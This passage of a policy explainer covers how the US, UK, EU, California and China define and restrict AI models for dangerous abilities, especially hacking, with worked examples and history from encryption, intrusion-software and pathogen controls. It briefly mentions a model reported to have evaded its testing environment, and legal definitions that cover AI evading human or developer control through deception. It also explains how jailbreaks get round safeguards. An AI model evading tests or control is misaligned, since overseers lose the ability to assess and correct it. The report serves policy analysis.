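# How governments restrict AI models for particular abilities such as cyber-offence

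## What does it mean to restrict a model for one ability?

On 23 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test AI models for their governments, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They measured how well the model could hack and whether its built-in protections stopped it from hacking (CAISI, 2026), but did not judge how good it was overall.

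A government that restricts a model for one ability tests it for a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause serious harm if misused, and limits the model according to the result. It does not base the decision on the model's general capability, which is how good the model is across many kinds of task and which developers and reviewers often sum up in one index. The restriction might be a delay before release, a rule that only vetted users may have the model (trusted access), or an order to withdraw it. Governments have done this most often for cyber-offence, the use of a model to break into computer systems. Biological and chemical weapons are the other main concern.

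### General capability, hacking ability and safeguards

Officials can ask how capable a model is in general, how capable it is at one harmful task, and whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from using an ability it has. People often treat the three questions as one, which causes much of the confusion about "dangerous models".

CAISI came close to assessing general ability when it tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It tested software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning as well as hacking, and judged the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time. CAISI's Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking and safeguards, which may be partly because it was preliminary.

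Hacking ability is made up of several skills. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A model may be good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at writing exploits that work, or it may do both well but lose track of what it is doing during a long attack across a company's network. For this reason, the Kimi K3 testers measured exploit-writing and network attack separately.

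All of these skills are dual-use, meaning they have both harmful and legitimate uses. A hospital's security staff search its software for vulnerabilities to repair them before criminals can use them, and they may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and which governments already control by international agreement. Harmful and legitimate uses are unusually hard to tell apart in hacking, because a security check differs from a break-in mostly in whether the system's owner agreed to it, and a request to look for flaws in a server can read the same either way.

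The two main kinds of safeguard are training a model to refuse certain requests and adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse and safeguards as separate research areas. One team studies how much AI systems can help with attacks, and another studies how well current protections prevent misuse.

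The separation affects how to read a test result. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers likewise switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models they used for comparison. These safeguards stay on in the versions sold to the public. A high hacking score for one of those models therefore measures what it can do without them, and an ordinary customer may get much less help with hacking.

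Suppose one company has built a model called Alder, another has built one called Birch, and a government tests both.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a general index, out of 100 | 80 | 65 |
| Working exploits for 100 test vulnerabilities, safeguards off | 20 | 45 |
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | 40 | 95 |

Most customers would prefer Alder. Birch is better at hacking but also has much stronger safeguards. Which model should worry an official more depends on how people access it. Suppose users can only send requests to the company's own servers, and a criminal asks each model once for an exploit for each of the 100 vulnerabilities. Alder's safeguards let through about 60 of those requests, and Birch's let through about five. If the safeguards block easy and hard cases at the same rate, the criminal gets about 12 working exploits from Alder (0.60 × 20) and about two from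 Birch (0.05 × 45).

That sum makes Birch look better than it is, because attackers seldom give up after one refusal. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). A jailbreak is worse for the defender, since whoever finds one can reuse it and share it.

Now suppose that both companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. A developer with closed weights keeps those numbers on its own machines, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off users. Once the weights are open, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. The download does not include the company's classifiers, and the new owner can change the model's trained refusals. The bottom row of the table then matters little, and Birch, with 45 exploits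 to Alder's 20, becomes the more dangerous of the two.

Kimi K3 ranks higher on general benchmarks than it does at hacking. Bloomberg's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that its scores on industry benchmarks rivalled those of the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The joint assessment placed it well below the strongest American models at hacking, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot has released its weights. An official who relied on the general benchmarks would have overrated Kimi K3's hacking ability, but looking only at that ability would have missed how few barriers kept the public from using it.

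### What sets off a rule

Any rule that applies to only some models needs a threshold at which it starts to apply. Lawmakers can base the threshold on the amount of computing used to train a model, the model's general capability, or one specific ability.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. If Alder has 500 billion weights and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations. This measure appeals to regulators because the developer knows the figure before training starts, and nobody has to run a test or argue over its result. A compute threshold is meant to catch the largest models early, on the assumption that more compute increases every ability, including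 those nobody has thought to look for.

But compute is an indirect measure of ability. It doesn't reflect what the developer trained the model to do, and as training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

A threshold on general capability comes closer to measuring what a model can do. It is meant to catch models that are good at most things, because they could probably cause harm in several ways, some of them unforeseen. But it also covers a model whose strengths are law, translation and arithmetic, and it may miss a middling model that is excellent at hacking.

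A threshold on a specific ability is meant to cover the models that can do the harmful thing, regardless of their size or other abilities. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". If Birch used a third as much computing power as Alder, a compute threshold between the two would cover Alder but not Birch, as would a threshold of 70 on the general index. A threshold of 30 exploits would instead cover Birch but not Alder.

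This precision has drawbacks. Somebody must name the ability in advance, build a test for it and run the test on every model that might qualify. The result also depends on elicitation, which is how hard testers try to bring out a model's full ability using tools, instructions and computing budget. A half-hearted test can pass a dangerous model. Developers also cannot tell beforehand which side of the line a model will fall on. A secret threshold makes this problem worse, and it is the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy's main complaint about the American arrangement. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export-control officials have for decades published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds at which their rules apply, while keeping their assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants the government to do the same for AI, with a public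 screen based on computing or capability, so that developers know a review is coming, followed by classified tests. A screen based on computing would be a simple first filter before the ability test decides the matter, although it could miss a small specialised hacking model.

### The turn to single abilities in 2026

Both governments had narrowed their attention to security before the events of 2026. In Britain, the responsible minister renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told the UK Parliament that its work did not focus on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's broader AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025. When the US Department of Commerce announced CAISI as the successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had long used national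 security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find highly complicated vulnerabilities and work out ways to exploit them, and by June it had found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic described it as "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity and gave it only to approved organisations. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) describes the alarm that followed among governments, banks and utility companies. In early May, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before launch, and the White House began to consider a formal review, which would have been a departure from its light-touch approach.

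This led in June to an order about cyber risk alone. In its preamble (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), Trump still refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* nonetheless calls it the administration's first action to directly confront the national security implications of advanced models. Later that month, the government went further and barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models.

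A government hostile to AI regulation has understandable reasons to focus on a single ability. A rule about hacking doesn't affect most models, and the officials who defend government networks already had reason to care about hacking. Mythos had also provided unusually concrete evidence in the form of flaws in real software, whereas warnings about AI in general had relied on forecasts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Matthew Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the Defense Department, is also critical. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, he welcomes the new attention to cyber risk but warns that too much caution could waste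 the time American organisations have to repair their software with such models before adversaries have anything comparable.

### The agencies involved

AISI is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading models before and after release and informs policymakers of the risks. In July 2026 the prime minister moved it from the science department to the centre of government, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is the AI industry's main point of contact for government testing and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on dual-use technology. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency,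 handles the classified work, and under the June order its director decides which models pass the hacking threshold.

By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to NIST, though most documents about its work use the old name. AP put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

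The NSA's role has grown beyond testing finished models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this research, but it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

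## How do laws and orders define a dangerous ability?

The June order that gave the NSA director this role restricts "advanced cyber capabilities" but does not describe them in the text published in the Federal Register. President Trump left officials to decide, in a classified process, what the phrase means and how much of the ability makes a model a covered frontier model. Other lawmakers have defined dangerous abilities in more detail and in quite different ways.

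President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 listed tasks that would make a model dangerous if it could perform them. The European Union's AI Act (2024) instead picks out the most capable general models. Companies can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice (2025), which lists cyber offence among the risks they must examine. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) combines a computing threshold with a description of catastrophic harm. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*) to ban or license the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

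| Text | Status | What brings a model in | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Revoked January 2025 | High performance at dangerous tasks; in the interim, more than 10²⁶ training operations | Reports to the Commerce Department |
| AI Act (EU) | In force; duties for these models began in August 2025 | Capabilities equal to the most advanced models', presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
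| Code of Practice (EU) | In use, voluntary | Same models as the Act | Assessment of four named risks, including cyber offence |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports and, for large developers, a published safety plan |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | In force, voluntary for developers | "Advanced cyber capabilities" above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days of government access before other trusted partners get the model |
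| Announcement No. 48 (China) | Draft; comments closed 15 November 2026 | Listed hacking functions, or sheer size, or a "world-leading" rank | Export ban or export licence |

One part of the Chinese announcement already has legal force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with MOFCOM, including exports already under way on that date. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), warns companies not to confuse that duty with the proposed bans and licences, which are not yet law.

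### Naming the task

The most direct way to define a dangerous ability is to name what the model can do, as Biden's order did in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of weights, broad training data and uses in many contexts. It also had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

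The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. The third was evading human control through deception.

The definition sensibly covered models whose developers had supplied safeguards, so that a model was judged by what it could do without them. The clause about easy modification was also well considered, because it covered open-weight models that a new owner could retrain for harm at little cost. The example about weapons rightly focused on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

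The cyber example has no comparable test. A good defensive security scanner also finds and exploits vulnerabilities automatically, so the definition covers the best defensive tools as well as the best offensive ones. The order did not set a number for "high levels of performance" or specify whether to compare a model with an expert, an ordinary programmer or existing software. The definition also required both a wide range of targets and usefulness in many contexts, so it could miss a model that was superb at attacking one make of industrial controller.

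China's drafters have tried to reduce the overlap by dividing hacking into smaller tasks. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, the draft rules would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack sensitive systems. Exporting technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would require only a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal links this milder treatment to the defensive as well as offensive uses of vulnerability discovery.

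This is a sensible distinction for specialised products. A program that keeps rewriting malware until antivirus software fails to recognise it has few legitimate buyers, though some security firms use such programs to test their own defences. The distinction is harder to apply to a large language model, which may find a flaw, write an exploit and disguise it, depending on what the user asks for. An exporter then has one set of weights that falls under both a licensing rule and a ban. Exploit-writing lies between the two listed tasks and could be argued to fall under either rule.

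### Counting the computing

Biden's order listed the tasks that worried the government, but officials needed a rule they could apply before anyone had worked out how to test for them. The reporting duty therefore applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department set technical conditions. The department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order, so the computing threshold determined who had to report for as long as the order lasted.

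The order's figure of 10²⁶ remained in use after the order ended. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that both SB 53 and the Chinese draft use it, and that MOFCOM said it had consulted international practice. De Mooy finds the same figure in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill before Congress. The EU uses a lower figure, 10²⁵.

That tenfold difference currently affects how the largest Chinese models would be classified. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached 10²⁶ operations, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. European law would presume that models of that size carry systemic risk. SB 53 would not count them as frontier models, however well they could hack.

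Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, and many save it with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of a model's weights on any one piece of text. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights but uses 100 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Only the active weights count towards the total, which is 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is well below the American and Chinese figures. If all the weights had been active, the total would have been twenty times as large, at 2.4 × 10²⁶.

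This is probably why the Chinese draft also has a size test, which covers any model with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights). *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max among the models above that threshold. ChinaTalk counted four such Chinese models and pointed out that a developer could avoid the test by stopping just short of 2 trillion parameters.

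De Mooy observes that developers can get round a compute threshold too, by arranging their training to stay below it. They can also change what a finished model does with further training that barely adds to the total. This matters especially for hacking, because a few weeks of practice on security exercises might greatly improve a model's skill while adding only 1% to its training compute.

Biden's order did set one computing threshold for a particular danger. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, had to be reported above 10²³ operations, a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. The lower threshold was workable because those models could be identified by their training data. Hacking models can't be identified this way, because nearly every general model learns from large amounts of computer code, which a hacking model also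 needs.

### Comparing a model with the leaders

Under the AI Act, the extra duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but the company may argue that its model is unusual and does not present systemic risks. The European Commission may also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results, the model's degree of autonomy and the number of business users.

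European lawmakers use general capability to choose which models come under review, and particular abilities to decide what developers must examine. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to assess those models for cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This approach still has the usual weakness of a general threshold, since a small model that is good only at hacking may never come under review.

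The Chinese draft also has a ranking test. The core technology of a large model needs an export licence if the model is "world-leading", which the drafters explain as being in the global top ten at the time of export. ChinaTalk reports that the ranking may be based on overall performance, specialised capabilities, worldwide usage, safety performance, training efficiency or something else. The drafters do not name a ranking body, and existing ranking bodies often disagree.

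Under this wording, a model could need a licence because it was among the ten safest in the world. A cheap and popular model of middling ability could qualify through its volume of use. These results fit a rule meant to keep valuable technology at home better than a rule about danger. ChinaTalk classes the test for large models among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property, and the hacking items among those that mainly protect state security. In its explanation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. A government worried only about misuse would have less reason to do that.

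Any test based on rank has this defect to some degree, because rank doesn't measure what a model can do. If eleven better models come out in the year after a model's release, it leaves the top ten but is still as good at hacking as it was before. The software it attacks may have improved by then, though the systems of small hospitals and town councils often have not. A rank test can also cover models that aren't dangerous, since there would be a top ten even if every model were bad at hacking.

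### Describing the harm

California's SB 53 defines the harm it is meant to prevent more carefully than most such laws do. It describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user. The list includes cyberattacks only if the model carries them out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

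That last condition would arguably exclude an attack that a criminal gang directed itself after using a model to find the flaw and write the exploit, even if the attack shut down a country's ports. The single-incident rule would exclude a thousand extortion attacks that cost their victims $2 million each. Together they would do $2 billion of damage, but each would fall far below the threshold. It is also doubtful whether copying the medical records of a hundred million people counts as damage to property.

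Under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier model". If its developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the law's definition of catastrophic risk determines what the developer must plan for. The definition excludes risks from information that a model's user could find elsewhere in much the same form. This roughly limits it to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible.

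The Code of Practice describes harm more loosely. Its cyber-offence entry concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, and mentions models that make such attacks easier for newcomers or more damaging when experts carry them out. It sets no minimum number of victims and does not require the model to act alone, so it would cover the port attack. But competent assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a model "significantly" lowers the barriers to such attacks.

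Definitions based on harm come closest to what the public cares about, and they exclude models that are clever but harmless. However, they are a poor way to distinguish between models in advance, because the damage from an attack depends on the victims as well as the model. A mediocre model might cause a billion-dollar loss at a company that had ignored a known flaw for years, while a much better model might cause no loss if the people who repair the software got it first.

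### Naming the target

The Chinese draft is unusual in specifying possible targets. According to Akin, it would ban malicious-code technology "capable of attacking" critical information infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* gives the official reasoning in English, which is that such technology could threaten both China and the rest of the world if malicious groups obtained it.

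How much this covers depends on whether "capable" refers to what a tool can do or what it was built to do. A ministry and a shopkeeper may run the same operating system and database, so an exploit that works on one will often work on the other. If capability is enough, the ban covers almost any model that is good at writing exploits, and limiting it to critical infrastructure barely narrows it. If the exporter must have designed the tool for such targets, the ban covers a program made to disable power stations but not a general hacking model, which is the greater worry. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that both matter, and advise companies to check a product's actual functions, intended use and technical measurements before classifying it.

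Another proposed ban concerns high-performance AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. Chan reports that it would apply to agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence and critical infrastructure. This description specifies where an agent works and does not require it to attack anything, so the ban could cover an agent that guards an electricity network against intruders. Banning such an agent would suit a government that wants to keep its own defences secret, but it would not restrict offensive ability.

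Two exceptions would further limit the Chinese rules. The rules would not cover AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, and Akin says this exception applies to every AI item on the list, including banned ones. According to the ministry's answers printed by IT之家, letting foreigners use a restricted large model over the internet does not count as exporting it, but installing it on a foreign customer's machines does.

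These exceptions are reasonable for a rule about exporting technology, since a published model is no longer secret and a customer who sends requests over the internet never receives the weights. They are much less reasonable for a rule about hacking, because an attacker can use a model without having its weights, and weights that anyone can download are the easiest to misuse. The ministry also plans nearly automatic licences for open-source releases of restricted AI technology, so a developer that published a large general model would probably face little more than paperwork.

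### Leaving the ability undefined

Executive Order 14409 uses none of these techniques in public. It lists no tasks, sets no computing figure or level of harm, specifies no type of target, and does not use the word "offensive". Read literally, its term "advanced cyber capabilities" would include great skill at repairing software. The law firm A&O Shearman concludes in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) that leaving the definition to a classified process preserves flexibility but creates ambiguity in the near term.

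There is a case for keeping the definition flexible, because any published list of hacking skills would soon be out of date and developers could train models to get around a precise public test. But outsiders cannot tell what the definition wrongly includes or misses, because most of it is secret.

The order concerns only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but could not hack would not be a covered frontier model. The framework is also voluntary, so it relies on developers to come forward. That makes the order a weak tool against a foreign company that publishes its weights, or a small American one that prefers not to take part.

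The order uses the label to widen access to models as well as to restrict it. It directs officials to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The definition's wording may be neutral partly because leaving out models with mainly defensive strengths would work against this aim.

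In the order, Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access or damage computers without authorisation. Prosecutors can consider whether the system's owner consented because they examine a particular act after it has happened, but nobody can test a model before release for whether its users will have that consent.

### Two invented models under every definition

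Suppose one company builds a mid-sized model called Rowan that is excellent at hacking and weak at nearly everything else. Another builds a large general model called Cedar and reduces its hacking ability before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot did this with recent models. Neither Rowan's nor Cedar's developer has published its model's weights, and Cedar's developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

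| | Rowan | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, all active | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Training operations | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Score on a general index, out of 100 | 40 | 92 |
| Working exploits for 100 test vulnerabilities | 70 | 5 |

Most officials worried about hacking would want to restrict Rowan and leave Cedar alone. The definitions give these results:

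| Definition | Rowan | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, dangerous tasks | Probably covered | Not covered for hacking |
| Executive Order 14110, interim figure | Not covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Not presumed; the Commission might designate it | Presumed to be covered |
| Code of Practice, cyber offence | Examined only if the Act covers it | Examined, probably with a finding of low risk |
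| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered |
| Executive Order 14409 | Almost certainly covered, if its developer takes part | Almost certainly not covered |
| Chinese draft, hacking functions | Licence or ban | Not covered |
| Chinese draft, large-model test | Perhaps, through a specialist ranking | Licence |

Every definition based on computing power misclassifies both models. The two American orders do better where they refer to hacking itself. The task wording in Biden's order probably covers Rowan, though the model is weak outside hacking and so may not be useful across the wide range of contexts the order requires. But that wording never became the working test, and the threshold in Trump's order is secret.

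Rowan's position in Europe is the least certain. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or certain other kinds of output. Rowan's training was well above that threshold, but under the same guidelines a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks may fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models. If Rowan is general enough, the Commission must still decide whether a model that equals the best at one skill matches "the most advanced" models. The text can be read either way, and a cautious regulator would probably say it does.

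The Chinese draft is the only text likely to restrict both models, because it uses a test of function as well as tests of size and rank. Cedar's developer could apply for a licence, or avoid needing one by serving foreign customers over the internet, but Rowan's developer would face an outright ban if the model passed the thresholds for malicious code. The ministry's answer about internet access mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a developer could offer a banned one that way.

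A real model like Rowan might be built from an existing one. Suppose a developer as skilled as Cedar's published a model as large as Cedar, and a small company then trained it further on hacking, using 10²⁴ operations. SB 53 counts the original training together with later modifications, so the new model's total is 1.81 × 10²⁶ operations and, on a plain reading, it is a frontier model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing, here 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The small company used a sixtieth of that threshold. Its model would be at least as dangerous as Rowan, but unless the Commission stepped in, the company would have none of the duties that European law places on developers of the most advanced models.

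## What did earlier controls on encryption, hacking tools and pathogens show?

Before today's AI models, US officials had trouble restricting dangerous abilities without restricting useful technology. They faced this problem with encryption in the 1990s, pathogen research from 2012 and hacking tools from 2013. In all three cases they later replaced or heavily revised their first rule.

### Encryption

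Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and medical records, but it can also hide a hostile government's messages from American intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the United States originally classed nearly all encryption as a munition, and the NSA advised on which products companies could sell abroad.

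Officials based the rule for ordinary commercial products on key length. A key is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In the early 1990s, the State Department generally let companies export products with 40-bit keys and decided case by case whether to allow products with longer keys. The rule was easy to apply because a company knew how long its keys were and nobody had to test the product.

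It became outdated, though, because the protection a key gives depends on how fast an eavesdropper's computer can try every possible key. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that a $400 circuit board could find a 40-bit key in about five hours, at a cost of eight cents per key over the board's life. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, but a company with $300,000 to spend on standard chips could still find one in an average of 19 days.

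The cryptographers recommended at least 75 bits for immediate protection. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price would double every 18 months, and each doubling cancels out one bit of key length. Over 20 years that comes to 13 or 14 bits, so they recommended 90 bits for data that had to stay secret that long.

The government always lagged behind this trend. At first it offered to allow longer keys in exchange for key recovery, a system in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. It later dropped that condition.

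| Date | What companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 40-bit keys |
| October 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company agreed to develop key recovery within two years; any length with key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys to most countries after one review; longer keys for banks, insurers, health organisations and some online merchants |
| January 2000 | Any length to non-government users after a review, except in seven countries |

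The rule targeted foreign governments and criminals, but much of the burden fell on American software companies and their customers abroad. The companies complained that making separate products for the domestic and foreign markets was impractical, and that foreign competitors already sold strong encryption. Blaze and colleagues pointed out that strong encryption needed hardly more computing power than weak encryption, so buyers had little reason to accept the weak kind.

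Under earlier controls, describing new encryption software at an American conference could count as an export if foreigners were in the audience. Some researchers sued on free-speech grounds, and the courts disagreed with one another, mostly over whether computer code was expression or a working device.

Some of the damage outlasted the rule. To comply, the designers of the protocols that secure web traffic included a deliberately weak mode, which many website operators never switched off. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, scanned the million most popular web domains in March 2015, 15 years after the government largely lifted the limits. They found that 8.4% of the secure sites still supported the weak mode, which left even visitors with modern browsers open to interception.

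### Hacking tools

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its control list. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) explains that the term referred to targeted surveillance tools, commonly called spyware or "state trojans".

The member states based the control on what the software does. They defined intrusion software as software "specially designed" or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation to "allow the execution of externally provided instructions". The states restricted the systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also restricted the technology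 for developing it, which in export law includes know-how.

This describes spyware well, but it also describes much of what security researchers produce. Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is serious. The exploit is intrusion software because it gets past the router's protections and makes the router run outside instructions. If she explains how it works to the manufacturer, the only company able to repair the flaw, she exports technology for developing intrusion software, which might require a licence. She could publish the same explanation without an export licence, because US export rules do not cover published information.

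*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft export-control rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, confirmed much of this reading. The draft covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which security firms use to break into a client's network at the client's request. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused one for any product that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

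The bureau expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licences, but admitted it did not know what the impact would be. It received almost 300 comments. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording overbroad and vague, and complained that the bureau's later explanations had fixed neither problem. Privacy International also thought the draft lacked clear protection for research.

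The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes how American officials decided that the flaw was in the international text and went back to the other Wassenaar states to renegotiate it. In December 2017 the states narrowed the entries for hardware and software to "command and control" systems, which suit an attacker better than a researcher. They also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, so the researcher in Ohio could now write to the manufacturer without a licence.

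The 2021 US rule also created an exception that lets companies export these items to most destinations without a licence. The exception excludes many foreign governments, as well as most private buyers in countries that the United States considers a security concern or has placed under an arms embargo. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". The bureau reviewed 980 shipments from 2020 in existing product categories that the rule affected, and found that 120 would need a licence.

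By then the definition of intrusion software mattered less than who was buying the tool and whether the owner of the target had agreed. This was a clear improvement for security testers, but the law firm Steptoe warned in *Cybersecurity Community Beware* that the rule still imposed compliance duties and costs on legitimate companies. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. Two months later the bureau had to add the same consent test to a separate exception for encryption products, a change that Mayer Brown (2022) describes as closing a potential loophole.

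### Pathogens

Biologists sometimes make a pathogen more dangerous in order to understand it or to prepare a vaccine. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up reviews for "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm.

To come under review, a federally funded project had to involve one of 15 listed agents, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or botulinum toxin. It also had to produce, or be likely to produce, one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Officials then decided whether the project was of concern and, if so, how to reduce the risk.

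Either list alone would have covered far too much. Officials using only the list of agents would have had to review a project to develop a faster anthrax test. The list of effects alone would have covered thousands of routine experiments, because biologists often give harmless laboratory bacteria resistance to an antibiotic to keep track of them. The US Government (2013) also noted, in a draft of a companion policy for universities and other institutions, that this kind of oversight would be new to many of them, and said it was limiting the scope for now.

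The short lists limited mistaken reviews but left gaps. A newly discovered virus would not be on the list of agents, however dangerous an experiment made it. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, acknowledges that research outside the lists may also be of concern. Institutions could review such work themselves, but without federal oversight.

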